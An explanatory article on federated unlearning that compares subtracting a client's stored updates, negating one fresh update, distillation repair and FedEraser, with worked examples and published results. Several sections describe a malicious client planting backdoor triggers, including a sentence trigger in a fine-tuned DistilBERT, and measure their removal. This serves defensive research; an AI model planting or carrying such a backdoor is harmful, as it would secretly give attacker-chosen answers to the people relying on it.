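# Removing a client's contribution from a federated model by negating its updates

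## Federated training and what it means to remove a client

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, called clients, without gathering the data in one place. Clients may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server the resulting change in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The server merges these changes into one shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and the standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg).

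In federated training, each client keeps its raw data but shares what the model learned from them. When a client withdraws, its influence stays in the shared weights, mixed with that of the other clients. Federated unlearning is the attempt to remove that influence while preserving what the model learned from the remaining clients. One family of methods runs the leaving client's learning in reverse by subtracting its recorded updates, negating one new update, ascending the loss on its data, or subtracting a task vector (the change in weights produced by fine-tuning on its data). Judging any of these methods requires knowing what an update is and what the model would look like if the client had never taken part.

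### One round of federated averaging

A round begins when the server picks some of the clients, usually at random, and sends them the current weights, w(t). Each chosen client then runs ordinary gradient descent on its own data. It computes the gradient of its loss, which is the direction in which its error grows fastest, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats this for an agreed number of passes over the data. The client's *update* is the weights it ends with minus the weights it received. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to clients with more examples, and adds the result to the shared model:

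w(t+1) = w(t) + server rate × average update

The operator chooses the server rate. In the original algorithm, the server replaces the shared weights with the average of the clients' weights. This is equivalent to using a server rate of 1, because every client starts from the same w(t).

Averaging models works better when they start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on 600 images each and then averaged their weights. When the networks had started from different random weights, the average was a bad model. When they had started from the same weights, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either parent. FedAvg therefore gives clients a common start in every round. An update is meaningful only relative to the weights the client received, which makes it difficult to remove an old update from a model that has since changed.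 McMahan and colleagues did not anticipate such removal and saw no reason to store updates after the server had applied them.

### The negative of an update as a gradient

If each client takes exactly one gradient step of size η, using all its data, its update is −η times its gradient. The average update is then −η times the gradient of the average loss, so negating it gives the server the true gradient, up to the factor η. In this case, FedAvg is gradient descent on all the clients' data at once.

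Clients normally take many steps, to save on communication. The update of a client that takes K steps is

update = −η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)

where g₁ is the gradient at the weights it received, g₂ the gradient at the point it reached after one step, and so on. The sum is no longer the gradient of anything at w(t), though it still points roughly downhill for that client. Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, proposed to treat it as a gradient anyway. They rewrote the server's rule as

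w(t+1) = w(t) − server rate × (−average update)

and named the quantity in brackets the *pseudo-gradient*. FedAvg is then gradient descent on the pseudo-gradient with a server rate of 1, and nothing stops an operator from choosing another rate, or a more elaborate optimiser such as Adam.

Reddi and colleagues justified treating the pseudo-gradient as a gradient by proving that three optimisers that use it converge. The proofs cover non-convex losses, like those of neural networks, but require smooth losses, bounded gradients and sufficiently small client steps. The client's step size must also shrink over time for the error from the extra local steps to vanish. The theorems concern the average over clients. *FDA-Opt* (2025), a later method in the same line, justifies relying on the pseudo-gradient partly on the grounds that it draws on many clients' data.

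Neither the theorem nor the pooling supports negating a single client's update. Still, if adding the update lowers that client's loss, moving the model in the opposite direction should raise it, at least for small steps. *Federated Unlearning Made Practical* (Mora, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) builds a removal method on this idea.

### Why anyone would remove a client

Papers in this field most often cite a legal motive. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on any of several grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. It has exceptions, including for legal obligations and some scientific research. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's data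 protection regulators, reports in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) that erasure is among the most frequently exercised data protection rights.

Article 17 does not mention trained models, so it is less clear that the right to erasure covers a model's weights. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB takes the view that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that regulators must decide case by case whether a model counts as anonymous. If they find that a developer processed data unlawfully, they may order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model itself. They may also consider retraining as a milder remedy. Federated training is not exempt just because the raw data stays local. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, cautions in its *TechDispatch on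 Federated Learning* against assuming that either the exchanged data or the finished model is anonymous.

Removing a client also does not always correspond to what a legal deletion request asks for, because the right belongs to a person and a client may be an institution. If the client is someone's phone, removing it is nearly the same as honouring that person's request. But when the client is a hospital, one patient's request concerns only a few records among thousands.

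Security is a second reason to remove a client. A malicious client can train on doctored examples to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose. Other clients do harm unintentionally, with mislabelled or corrupted data. In both cases the operator rather than the client wants the removal, and a method that needs the client's honest cooperation is of little use against an attacker.

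Removing a client also differs from other kinds of unlearning, and the right outcome differs with it. Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning*, a survey of the field, distinguish three targets:

- In sample unlearning, a client withdraws some of its examples and stays in the federation.
- In class unlearning, the model should lose a whole category, such as every image of a truck, whoever supplied it. Accuracy on that category should ideally fall to zero.
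- In client unlearning, one client's entire dataset goes. If other clients also hold pictures of trucks, the model should go on recognising trucks, including most of those in the departed client's photographs.

Client unlearning and class unlearning coincide only when one client holds all the examples of a class. Removing a capability, such as the ability to give instructions for making a weapon, differs from both because it succeeds when the model fails at the task, regardless of whose data it learned from. Removing a client does not require the model to fail at a task.

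### The retrained model as the standard

After removal, the model should be the one that training would have produced had the client never joined. Researchers call this the retrained model, since the direct way to get it is to discard the shared model and train again without that client. Training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the choice of clients, so the standard is a range of models rather than a single one. Under Romandini and colleagues' formal definition, removal succeeds approximately if the information an attacker could extract from the unlearned model has nearly the same probability distribution as the information they could extract from the retrained one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, must be below a small threshold.

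Retraining meets this definition by construction, but it takes so much work that researchers have looked for other methods. All the remaining clients have to repeat their training, and some may have lost interest or gone offline for good. A federation with frequent removal requests would hardly ever finish. Repairing only the rounds in which the leaving client took part does not avoid the problem, because the client's influence carries into later rounds. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as knowledge permeation. The server sends the merged model to everyone, so every later update starts from weights that the leaving client has already changed.

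A server can stop inviting a client and wait for its influence on the model to fade. Romandini and colleagues tested this in a simulated federation of 500 clients, with 4% taking part in each round and one client leaving at round 50 of 100. When all clients held similar data, the final model still made more accurate predictions on the departed client's data than a model never trained on that data. When the clients' data differed strongly, this advantage disappeared within a few rounds. Waiting therefore works in some cases, but the operator cannot inspect the clients' data to find out which case applies.

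### How to measure removal

Building the retrained model is affordable in experiments, and researchers use it as the reference for a handful of measures.

*Test accuracy* is the share of correct answers on examples that no client trained on. It measures how well the model still performs, but it is almost no help in determining whether a client's contribution has been removed. In one of Romandini and colleagues' comparisons, on the CIFAR-100 image collection with data spread unevenly across clients, test accuracy was 71.0% with a particular client in the federation and 70.9% without it.

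*Forget accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the forget data, which are the leaving client's training examples. The other clients' examples are the retained data. In the same comparison, forget accuracy was 94.6% when the model was trained with the client and 67.3% when it was trained without. Removal should therefore lower forget accuracy by about 27 points, to 67.3% rather than to zero. A model that scored zero on these images would have learned to get them wrong, which is a sign that the client had taken part in training.

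The target also shifts with the data. Mora and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 among ten clients and averaged over ten runs, removing a different client each time:

| How the images were divided | Forget accuracy, original model | Forget accuracy, retrained model | Test accuracy, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 79.8% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Unevenly | 62.9% | 33.5% | 51.0% |

When data is divided evenly among clients, the retrained model is about as accurate on the forget data as on any other unseen images. It is much less accurate on the forget data when the division is uneven, because the leaving client held a large share of certain classes and few other clients had examples of them. A forget accuracy of 50% would mean that a method had removed too much in the first setting and far too little in the second. Mora and colleagues therefore report the absolute difference between a method's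 forget accuracy and the retrained model's.

A *membership inference attack* uses a model's outputs to predict whether a given example was in its training data. Mora and colleagues use two such attacks and score each by the share of forget data it labels as members. One trains a small classifier to distinguish the model's confidence on retained data from its confidence on test data, then applies it to the forget data. The other labels an example a member if the model's loss on it is below the average training loss. In the evenly divided setting, the confidence attack labeled 78.2% of the forget data as members on the original model and 55.6% on the retrained model, which had seen none of them. A perfect removal would reproduce the retrained model's false positives, so the claim in *SoK* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2024), another review of the field, that successful unlearning brings attack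 scores of this kind to zero cannot be right in general for membership inference.

To measure *backdoor success rate*, researchers have the leaving client plant a trigger, such as a small patch of altered pixels with a wrong label, and after the removal they count how often the trigger still produces the chosen answer. Since nobody else's data contain the trigger, the retrained model should respond to it only by accident, so a low rate is the goal here. Jeong and colleagues point out that simple backdoors tend to fade during ordinary training. A low rate several rounds after a removal may therefore have nothing to do with the removal.

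Reversal usually damages the model, and the remaining clients then train it further in ordinary rounds. Mora and colleagues measure this extra training in *recovery rounds*, the number of rounds until test accuracy first reaches or passes the retrained model's.

All of these comparisons require the retrained model, which operators use removal methods to avoid building, and forget accuracy also requires data that only the leaving client holds. The comparisons can show in a laboratory that a method tends to work, but they are much harder to run on a live system after a real removal request.

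### A worked example

An example with a single weight is small enough to follow by hand. The weight w starts at 0, and there are two clients:

- the remaining client has loss ½(w − 0)², so its data favour w = 0;
- the leaving client has loss ½(w − 4)², so its data favour w = 4.

The two clients' gradients are w and w − 4. In each round, each client takes one gradient step of size 0.5, and the server averages the two updates with a server rate of 1.

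| Round | w at the start | Remaining client's update | Leaving client's update | Average update | w at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 |

Each round halves the distance between the shared model w and 2, the compromise between the two clients, so w converges to 2. Retraining without the leaving client starts at the remaining client's optimum, 0, so the retrained model stays there. Removal should therefore bring w back to 0.

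The leaving client also affected the updates in the other client's column. Training alone, the remaining client would have sent an update of 0 every time. It sent −0.5 and −0.75 to counteract the leaving client's shift of the model.

Loss on the forget data stands in for forget accuracy here, with high loss corresponding to low accuracy. The leaving client's loss is 2 at the compromise, w = 2, and 8 at the retrained model, which is the value to match. A reversal that overshot to w = −2 would raise it to 18. That might look like more thorough forgetting, but the remaining client's loss would be 2, the same as before the removal.

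The example makes removal look easier than it is in a neural network, because the remaining client's loss has only one minimum. If the leaving client stopped taking part after round 3, ordinary training would move w from 1.75 to 0.875, then 0.4375, and on towards 0, without reversing any updates. A neural network has many places where the remaining clients' loss is low, and further training might not reach the one that retraining would have reached.

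## Subtracting the client's recorded updates

The most literal way to reverse a client's learning is to record the changes it makes to the model and later take them out again. The idea comes from training on a single machine. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, proposed that a model's owner log which examples go into each batch, the small group of examples behind one training step, and store the change in weights that each batch produces. When someone asks for deletion, the owner subtracts the changes from every batch that contained that person's data:

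cleaned weights = trained weights − sum of the updates from the affected batches

They named this amnesiac unlearning and acknowledged its main flaw. Suppose a model learns from batches 0, 1 and 2, and the owner then subtracts the update from batch 1. The update from batch 2 remains, but it was computed from weights that batch 1 had already changed, so the result differs from a model trained only on batches 0 and 2.

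Graves and colleagues expected the difference to be small when few batches are affected. In their tests, accuracy stayed close to its original level as long as they removed at most 1% of the batches. On CIFAR-100, a membership inference attack recognised 97.5% of the target examples before the subtraction and none immediately after.

A single example can exceed that 1%. In *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, Becker and Liebig (2022) trained small networks on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits in batches of 32, so each image was in about 3% of the updates. Subtracting the updates for one image cut average test accuracy from 87% to 53%, and doing the same for ten images cut it to 18%. Networks retrained without the ten images stayed at 87%. The subtraction mostly removed what the networks had learned from other images in the same batches, and the weights moved back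 towards their untrained state.

Subtracting only part of each update can preserve more of the model's accuracy. In *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning*, Gogineni and Nadimi (2024) set part of each update to zero before storing it, then removed one digit class from three MNIST networks. Subtracting these partial updates left 94–98% accuracy on the other nine digits, compared with 52–68% for the full updates. Both methods reduced accuracy on the removed class to zero, the goal of class unlearning.

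### From batches to clients

Unlike a batch update, a federated update comes from a single client's data, so subtracting it does not remove anyone else's examples. But the other clients' later updates still depend on it.

Wu, Zhu and Mitra (2022) worked out the federated version in *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation*. Let N clients take part in each round, let u(t) be the leaving client's update in round t, and let a(t) be the average of all N updates. With a server learning rate of 1, the final model is the starting weights plus the sum of a(t) over all rounds. There are two obvious ways to take the client out of a round's average.

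The operator can average over the other N − 1 clients, which gives

N/(N − 1) × a(t) − 1/(N − 1) × u(t)

or suppose that the client took part but returned the model unchanged, which gives

a(t) − (1/N) × u(t)

Wu, Zhu and Mitra rejected the reweighted average because it magnifies the whole round's update by N/(N − 1), even in a round where the leaving client contributed almost nothing. The other clients computed their later updates on the model as it was, so any unnecessary change to an early round adds to the mismatch. The magnification is worst in small federations: a factor of 2 with two clients and 1.11 with ten. Setting the client's past updates to zero avoids it, and summing over all rounds leaves a short formula:

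unlearned model = final model − (1/N) × sum of the u(t) + correction for skew

Skew is the error that remains because other clients computed their later updates from a model the leaving client had already changed. Wu, Zhu and Mitra acknowledge that removing one update makes all later ones "invalid" and that the correction cannot be calculated without retraining. Their method therefore computes the first two terms and handles the skew in a separate repair step.

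### Subtraction in the worked example

In the example with a single weight, the leaving client sent updates of 2, 1.5 and 1.25 over three rounds. They sum to 4.75, and half of that is 2.375. The trained model's weight was 1.75, so subtraction gives 1.75 − 2.375 = −0.625. The retrained model's weight is 0.

| Rounds of training | Trained model | After subtraction | After reweighted subtraction | Retrained model |
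|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.75 | −0.625 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.998 | −4.001 | −8.002 | 0 |

After one round the subtraction is exact, because the remaining client computed its only update on the initial model. After that, the error grows. The subtraction leaves the starting weight plus half of the remaining client's updates, but those updates served only to counteract the leaving client's effect on the model, which the subtraction has removed.

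The error keeps growing after training converges. Near the compromise at w = 2, the leaving client sends about +1 in every round and the remaining client about −1. These updates cancel, so the model barely moves, but the sum of the leaving client's recorded updates keeps growing. Each extra round therefore shifts the result of the subtraction by about −0.5. After T rounds, the result is 1 − T/2 − 2^(−T). After 10 rounds it is about −4, where the remaining client's loss is 8, four times what it was before the removal.

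The table's apparent support for zero updates over reweighting depends on the clients pulling the model in opposite directions. If both clients had favoured w = 4, training would have brought the model to 4, with each client contributing half of the distance. Plain subtraction would then leave the model at 2, while retraining and reweighted subtraction would both give 4.

### What subtraction did to trained networks

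In their first experiments, Wu, Zhu and Mitra had one client plant a backdoor and then subtracted its updates. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 52.2% on MNIST and from 80.8% to 10.0% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they subtracted the updates after different numbers of MNIST rounds, accuracy never exceeded 60% and fell slightly as training went on. The worked example suggests such a decline, but a much steeper one.

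*Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) ran a larger test on eight combinations of data and network, each with ten clients whose data came from the same distribution. One client was an attacker from the first round on. In the image tasks, it altered a few pixels so that the model would, for example, classify a truck as a car. In the text tasks, the trigger was an innocuous sentence at the start of a review. Results for six of the eight combinations are below, with test accuracy first and backdoor success rate second, both in per cent and averaged over five runs.

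| Data and network | Before removal | Further training only | Retrained | Subtraction alone | Subtraction, then distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 98.9 / 98.9 | 99.2 / 77.2 | 98.7 / 0.3 | 93.6 / 0.1 | 98.7 / 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), VGG9 | 92.1 / 98.9 | 92.1 / 98.0 | 92.4 / 0.0 | 25.9 / 0.0 | 91.9 / 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 84.1 / 96.2 | 84.2 / 94.3 | 84.3 / 3.8 | 32.9 / 0.0 | 84.8 / 2.2 |
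| GTSRB (traffic signs), AlexNet | 99.7 / 96.0 | 99.7 / 86.5 | 99.6 / 0.0 | 11.2 / 0.0 | 99.2 / 0.0 |
| IMDB (film reviews), DistilBERT | 92.4 / 100 | 92.2 / 100 | 92.4 / 8.9 | 91.6 / 5.6 | 92.9 / 7.5 |
| Yelp (business reviews), DistilBERT | 61.4 / 100 | 61.3 / 100 | 61.9 / 0.2 | 51.6 / 0.5 | 61.8 / 0.4 |

Subtraction severely reduced the accuracy of most of the image classifiers. The size of the drop is hard to predict. Accuracy on MNIST fell by about 5 points here and by 46 in the earlier paper, although the two used similar networks and the same number of clients.

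DistilBERT, a small language model, did better, losing 0.8 points on IMDB and almost 10 on Yelp. A likely reason is that the clients only fine-tuned it, so most of its ability came from earlier training on general text, which the subtraction does not undo.

With further training alone, which shows the effect of simply waiting, the nine honest clients kept training the backdoored model on clean data. The backdoor hardly weakened. It still worked 94.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and every time on both sets of reviews. Passive forgetting was less effective here than in the results of Romandini and colleagues, where a departed client's advantage sometimes faded within a few rounds. The honest clients' data never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it. The worked example doesn't show this effect because its model has only one weight, which the remaining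 client's data determine.

### Repair by distillation

To undo the damage without calling on the clients, Wu, Zhu and Mitra used knowledge distillation, which trains one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The old, backdoored model is the teacher and the damaged model left by the subtraction is the student. The procedure runs entirely on the server:

1. The server feeds unlabelled examples to both models.
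2. It converts each model's raw scores z into probabilities, using exp(z/T) for each class divided by the sum over all classes. A temperature T above 1 flattens the probabilities, so that they also show which wrong answers the teacher considers nearly right.
3. It adjusts the student's weights to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and repeats.
4. At the end it sets T back to 1.

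The backdoor should not pass from teacher to student, because the teacher behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, and none of the server's examples contain it. The results support this. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, the backdoor's success rate after distillation was 2.2%, compared with 3.8% for the retrained model, where successes were only chance matches. Distillation also raised accuracy from 32.9% to 84.8%, slightly above the retrained model's 84.3%.

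Wu and colleagues also deliberately added the trigger to some of the server's MNIST examples. The student did not learn the backdoor as long as fewer than 10% of the examples carried the trigger. This matters when the trigger is a natural feature, such as stripes on a car, because an operator could not filter out those examples in advance. Such features are rare. Wu and colleagues found 21 striped cars among 6,000 CIFAR-10 images.

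Wu and colleagues tested whether distillation alone avoids the backdoor, which would make the subtraction unnecessary, by distilling the old model into a student with random weights. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, this student reached 78.6% accuracy and a backdoor success rate of 1.7%. Starting from the subtracted model instead gave about 6 points more accuracy, but the random student was just as free of the backdoor.

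The method requires the server to have suitable data. In these experiments, the server had as many examples as one client, drawn from the same collection as the clients' data. An operator who chose federated learning because nobody could gather such data centrally may not have comparable data.

A backdoor is also the most favourable test for distillation, because it stays hidden on ordinary inputs, while an honest client's data affects the model's answers to them. If a hospital contributed most of the examples of a rare disease, they would influence the old model's answers on ordinary scans, and the student would learn to reproduce those answers. Wu, Zhu and Mitra argue that distillation also protects a client who invokes the right to be forgotten, since it uses none of that client's data. But the teacher was trained on that data, and a low backdoor success rate cannot show that the student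 learned nothing from it through the teacher.

### Does subtraction guarantee a clean model?

Wu and colleagues go beyond their measurements and argue that subtraction "guarantees" the removal of the attacker's backdoor. They reason that after the first round the model consists of the starting weights plus every client's update, and only the attacker's update can have introduced the backdoor, so subtracting it leaves a clean model. They then extend this reasoning to each later round.

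The extension does not follow, because from the second round on, the honest clients train a model that already contains the backdoor, and their updates depend on it. In the worked example, the entire error of −0.625 comes from a client that never held the leaving client's data, and its sign reveals the direction in which the leaving client had shifted the model. A neural network's behaviour is also not a sum of separate contributions from each update, so removing the update that introduced a response does not prove that the remaining updates together do not produce it.

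Still, the claim may hold for most backdoors in practice, since honest clients have no examples that would strengthen the trigger. The zeros in the subtraction column are weak evidence for it. At 10.0% accuracy on ten classes, as in the first CIFAR-10 experiment, a model does no better than chance, and a model that gave every picture the same non-target label would also have a backdoor success rate of zero. The rates after distillation come from working models, but distillation suppresses backdoors by itself. In one MNIST test, four attackers each planted a different trigger with a different target digit. Subtracting one attacker's updates left the other three backdoors intact, and distillation then reduced those to a low level too.

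Better evidence comes from a comparison without distillation. Backdoor success was 0.6% when the honest clients fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 VGG16 model after the subtraction, and 94.3% when they fine-tuned it without the subtraction. The subtraction clearly caused this difference, and the model fine-tuned after it was working when Wu and colleagues tested it, with 84.3% accuracy.

Nearly all of these results come from clients with similar data. *FedCARE* (2026), which presents a newer removal method, omits client-removal results on evenly distributed data because redundancy between clients makes them look too good. Wu and colleagues did vary how unevenly they split MNIST among the clients, and found backdoor success near zero throughout. However, MNIST is an easy task, and they tested a backdoor rather than the ordinary knowledge that an unusual client contributes.

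### Estimating the skew or recomputing the updates

Other researchers have tried to deal with the skew directly. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Fast-FedUL*, wrote down exactly how the gap between the retrained model and the actual one develops. In each round it changes by two amounts:

new gap = old gap + average change in the remaining clients' updates + (1/N) × (average of the remaining clients' updates − leaving client's update)

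The "change" is the difference between the update a client would have sent in the retraining run and the one it did send. Everything else in the formula is on record. In round 2 of the worked example, the old gap is −1. The remaining client would have sent 0 instead of −0.5, a change of 0.5, and the last term is ½ × (−0.5 − 1.5) = −1. The new gap is therefore −1 + 0.5 − 1 = −1.5, which matches the models' values of 0 and 1.5.

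The server cannot observe the change, so Huynh and colleagues approximate it as a constant α times the old gap. They base the estimate on a Lipschitz condition, which assumes a limit on how quickly a client's gradient can change with the weights. This limits the size of a client's reaction but not its direction. In the worked example, the right value of α is −0.5. Setting α to 0 reproduces the reweighted subtraction and its error of −1.25, and a positive value would make the error larger. Huynh and colleagues report a backdoor success rate of 0.01%, main-task accuracy of up to 98% and a speed 1,000 times that of retraining, without further training. In a real network, however, a single α has to approximate the reactions of many clients across many weights.

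FedEraser, an older method, does not subtract anything. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Unlearning*, have the server store every client's update at regular intervals, for instance in every second round. To remove a client, the server returns to the starting model and rebuilds it from the remaining clients' stored updates. It applies the first stored updates as they are, because nobody had influenced the starting model. At each later step the remaining clients train briefly on the rebuilt model, and the server combines the new and the old update:

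recalibrated update = length of the stored update × direction of the new update

The server averages the recalibrated updates, adds the result to the rebuilt model and moves on to the next stored round. If clients do half the usual local training and the server skips every second round, this should take a quarter as much computation as retraining.

Liu, Ma and colleagues compared FedEraser with adding up the remaining clients' stored updates unchanged. That is essentially the reweighted subtraction which Wu, Zhu and Mitra rejected, applied to every second round. With 20 clients on CIFAR-10 the results were:

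| | Test accuracy | Forget accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored updates, unchanged | 40.8% | 33.9% | 0.13 s |
| FedEraser | 56.2% | 55.6% | 751 s |
| Retraining | about 56.7% | 57.7% | 3,010 s |

The uncorrected sum has by far the lowest forget accuracy, but it is 24 points below the retrained model's, so the low score does not indicate better removal. FedEraser's forget accuracy is within about 2 points of the retrained model's. Its weights were also closer on a census dataset, where the last layer of the rebuilt model deviated from the retrained model's by 4° on average, compared with 10.6° for the uncorrected sum.

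FedEraser can preserve some of the leaving client's influence through the stored update lengths. In the worked example, the remaining client's second and third updates had lengths of 0.5 and 0.75 only because the leaving client had moved the model. If the remaining client's new update at w = 0 were tiny instead of exactly zero, FedEraser would scale it up to length 0.5 and move the model off its optimum. The method also requires the remaining clients to be online and still have their data, which subtraction was supposed to make unnecessary.

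### Storage, identities and secure aggregation

Subtraction requires little storage. The formula uses only the sum of a client's updates, so the server can keep one running total per client, as Wu and colleagues point out. For 100 clients, that means 100 records, each as large as the model. FedEraser cannot work from totals. With 200 rounds and every second one stored, it would need 10,000 such records. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, a 2026 survey, places FedEraser among the methods that roll back a client's stored contributions, and credits this group with quicker recovery and fewer client contacts than full retraining. This grouping obscures FedEraser's need for a far larger archive and the clients' help.

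The server must also know which client sent each update. Romandini and colleagues list this as a requirement alongside the history itself, but it conflicts with secure aggregation, a common privacy measure. In secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. A single masked update looks like noise to the server, but the masks cancel in the sum, so the server learns only the total and has no record of the leaving client's updates to subtract.

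One compromise is to apply secure aggregation within small clusters of clients. *Guaranteeing Data Privacy in Federated Unlearning with Dynamic User Participation* (2024) combines this approach with an unlearning scheme based on the clusters. The server obtains one total per cluster, which narrows down where a client's influence entered but does not isolate the client's own updates.

The client, however, knows what it sent. It could keep a running total and submit the negative, masked like any other update, although an attacker would have no reason to do so. *EFU* (2025) goes further and encrypts updates so that the server cannot distinguish an unlearning update from a learning one, or skip it. Under such a system, the leaving client has to send a new update, computed on the current model, to remove its contribution.

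## Negating one new update from the leaving client

A server that has kept no records can still get one more update from the client that wants to leave. This is how PUF works, the method that Mora and colleagues built on the pseudo-gradient and named after "negated pseudo-gradients updates for federated unlearning". The client trains one last time on the current model, and the server applies the resulting update with its sign reversed:

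1. The client announces that it wants to leave and receives the current weights, as in any round.
2. It trains on its own data in the usual way, with the usual number of passes, and returns its update.
3. The server flips the sign of the update, multiplies it by a scale and adds it to the model.
4. The remaining clients carry on with ordinary training until the model's accuracy has recovered.

Mora and colleagues describe two versions. In a *special round*, only the leaving client takes part:

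new model = current model − scale × leaving client's update

If several clients leave at once, the server uses the average of their updates, weighted by how many examples each holds. In a *regular round*, the remaining clients take part as well, and the server adds their updates as it normally would:

new model = current model + sum of (share × update) over the remaining clients − scale × share × leaving client's update

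A client's share is its number of examples divided by the total held by all clients in the round. With ten clients of equal size, the leaving client's share is a tenth, so a scale of 20 in a regular round reverses its update as strongly as a scale of 2 in a special round. Mora and colleagues used these scales by default.

In the worked example, training has brought the model to the compromise at w = 2. The leaving client's gradient there is 2 − 4 = −2, so one step of size 0.5 gives an update of +1. A special round that negates this update moves the model to 1 with scale 1, and to 0, the retrained model, with scale 2. Scale 2 reaches the retrained model exactly by coincidence, because one step takes the leaving client halfway from 2 to its optimum at 4, and 0 happens to be the same distance from 2.

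A regular round, in which the remaining client also takes part, gives a different result. Each client's share is now a half, so the equivalent scale is 4, and the remaining client contributes an update of −1. The result is 2 − 0.5 − 2 = −0.5. The remaining client computed its update on a model that still contained the leaving client's influence, so its update counteracts some of that influence in addition to the reversal. The same skew makes subtracting old updates inaccurate, but here it covers only one round, and the next ordinary round halves the error to −0.25.

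### How this differs from subtracting history and from ascent

Subtracting recorded updates gave a worse result the longer training had lasted, reaching about −4 after ten rounds. A special round with scale 2 at that point gives −0.004. After a single round of training, subtraction is the better method because it is exact. The leaving client's new update from w = 1 is 1.5, so the special round overshoots to 1 − 2 × 1.5 = −2.

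A new update measures how far the client would still move the model, whereas the recorded updates measure how far it has already tried to move it. The new update is often the better guide. For example, if both clients favour w = 4, a case that plain subtraction got wrong, the new update is zero and negating it correctly leaves the model at 4. But if a network has memorised the leaving client's examples, its loss on them is almost zero, so the new update would also be small, even though a retrained model would do much worse on those examples.

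PUF resembles gradient ascent, in which the leaving client increases its own loss. The two are identical for a single local step and a scale of 1. They differ when the client takes several steps, because each gradient then depends on where the previous step ended. Three ordinary steps from w = 2 lead to 3, 3.5 and 3.75. The steps shrink as the client approaches its optimum, and negating their sum of 1.75 puts the model at 0.25. Three ascent steps lead to 1, −0.5 and −2.75, and each step is 1.5 times as large as the one before. Losses generally have no upper limit, so ascent needs a restraint, such as a cap on the gradients or on the total distance. The only setting in PUF is the scale, and the client runs its normal training code.

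### Tests on images and scans

Mora and colleagues tested PUF in the same ten-client setting as before, using CIFAR-10 as well as CIFAR-100. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, from scratch for 200 rounds. They also fine-tuned MiT-B0, a small vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, which needed only 50 rounds. For a task other than classification, they trained a third network to outline the prostate in MRI scans from six data providers, each acting as a client.

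The table compares PUF with projected gradient ascent, which keeps the ascent within a fixed distance of a reference model, and with NoT, which negates part of the model itself. It gives forget accuracy at the end of recovery, in per cent, with the number of recovery rounds in brackets.

| Data and network | Original | Retrained | Projected ascent | NoT | PUF, special round | PUF, regular round |
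|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, even, ResNet-18 | 79.8 | 58.0 | 72.8 (12.1) | 70.5 (6.5) | 62.8 (4.1) | 62.4 (5.2) |
| CIFAR-100, uneven, ResNet-18 | 62.9 | 33.5 | 37.4 (7.0) | 43.3 (12.8) | 35.0 (7.3) | 33.7 (8.0) |
| CIFAR-10, uneven, ResNet-18 | 88.6 | 81.1 | 84.3 (11.5) | 84.3 (16.9) | 82.3 (10.4) | 82.2 (13.1) |
| CIFAR-100, uneven, MiT-B0 | 84.3 | 57.8 | 62.2 (6.9) | 67.9 (15.5) | 60.0 (13.8) | 59.5 (17.0) |
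| Two clients leave, CIFAR-100, uneven, ResNet-18 | 63.1 | 30.1 | – | 39.2 (6.6) | 34.1 (3.2) | 31.2 (8.0) |
| Two clients leave, CIFAR-100, uneven, MiT-B0 | 84.6 | 54.3 | – | 69.9 (3.2) | 60.6 (6.0) | 56.6 (16.0) |

On evenly divided CIFAR-100, retraining lowered forget accuracy by about 22 points. PUF achieved about four fifths of that reduction, NoT a little over two fifths, and projected ascent a third. PUF also recovered fastest, but its forget accuracy stayed more than 4 points above the target, possibly because some of the departed client's influence remained.

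On unevenly divided data, PUF came closer to the retrained model, but the averages understate how far apart the two were in single runs. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the regular round's average of 33.7% is almost the same as the retrained model's 33.5%, yet the typical distance in a single run was 2.4 points. PUF removed too much of some clients' contributions and too little of others', and these errors cancelled out in the average. It still did better than projected ascent (4.3 points) and NoT (9.9 points). The ranking was the same when clients made ten passes over their data in each round instead of one.

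The pre-trained transformer is the exception on speed. Projected ascent recovered there in 6.9 rounds, about half as many as recovery took after a special round, though its forget accuracy was further from the retrained model's. Unlearning also has less to save in this case because retraining takes only 50 rounds, of which the regular version of PUF saved about two thirds. With ResNet-18 on evenly divided data, a special round and about four recovery rounds replaced 200 rounds of retraining.

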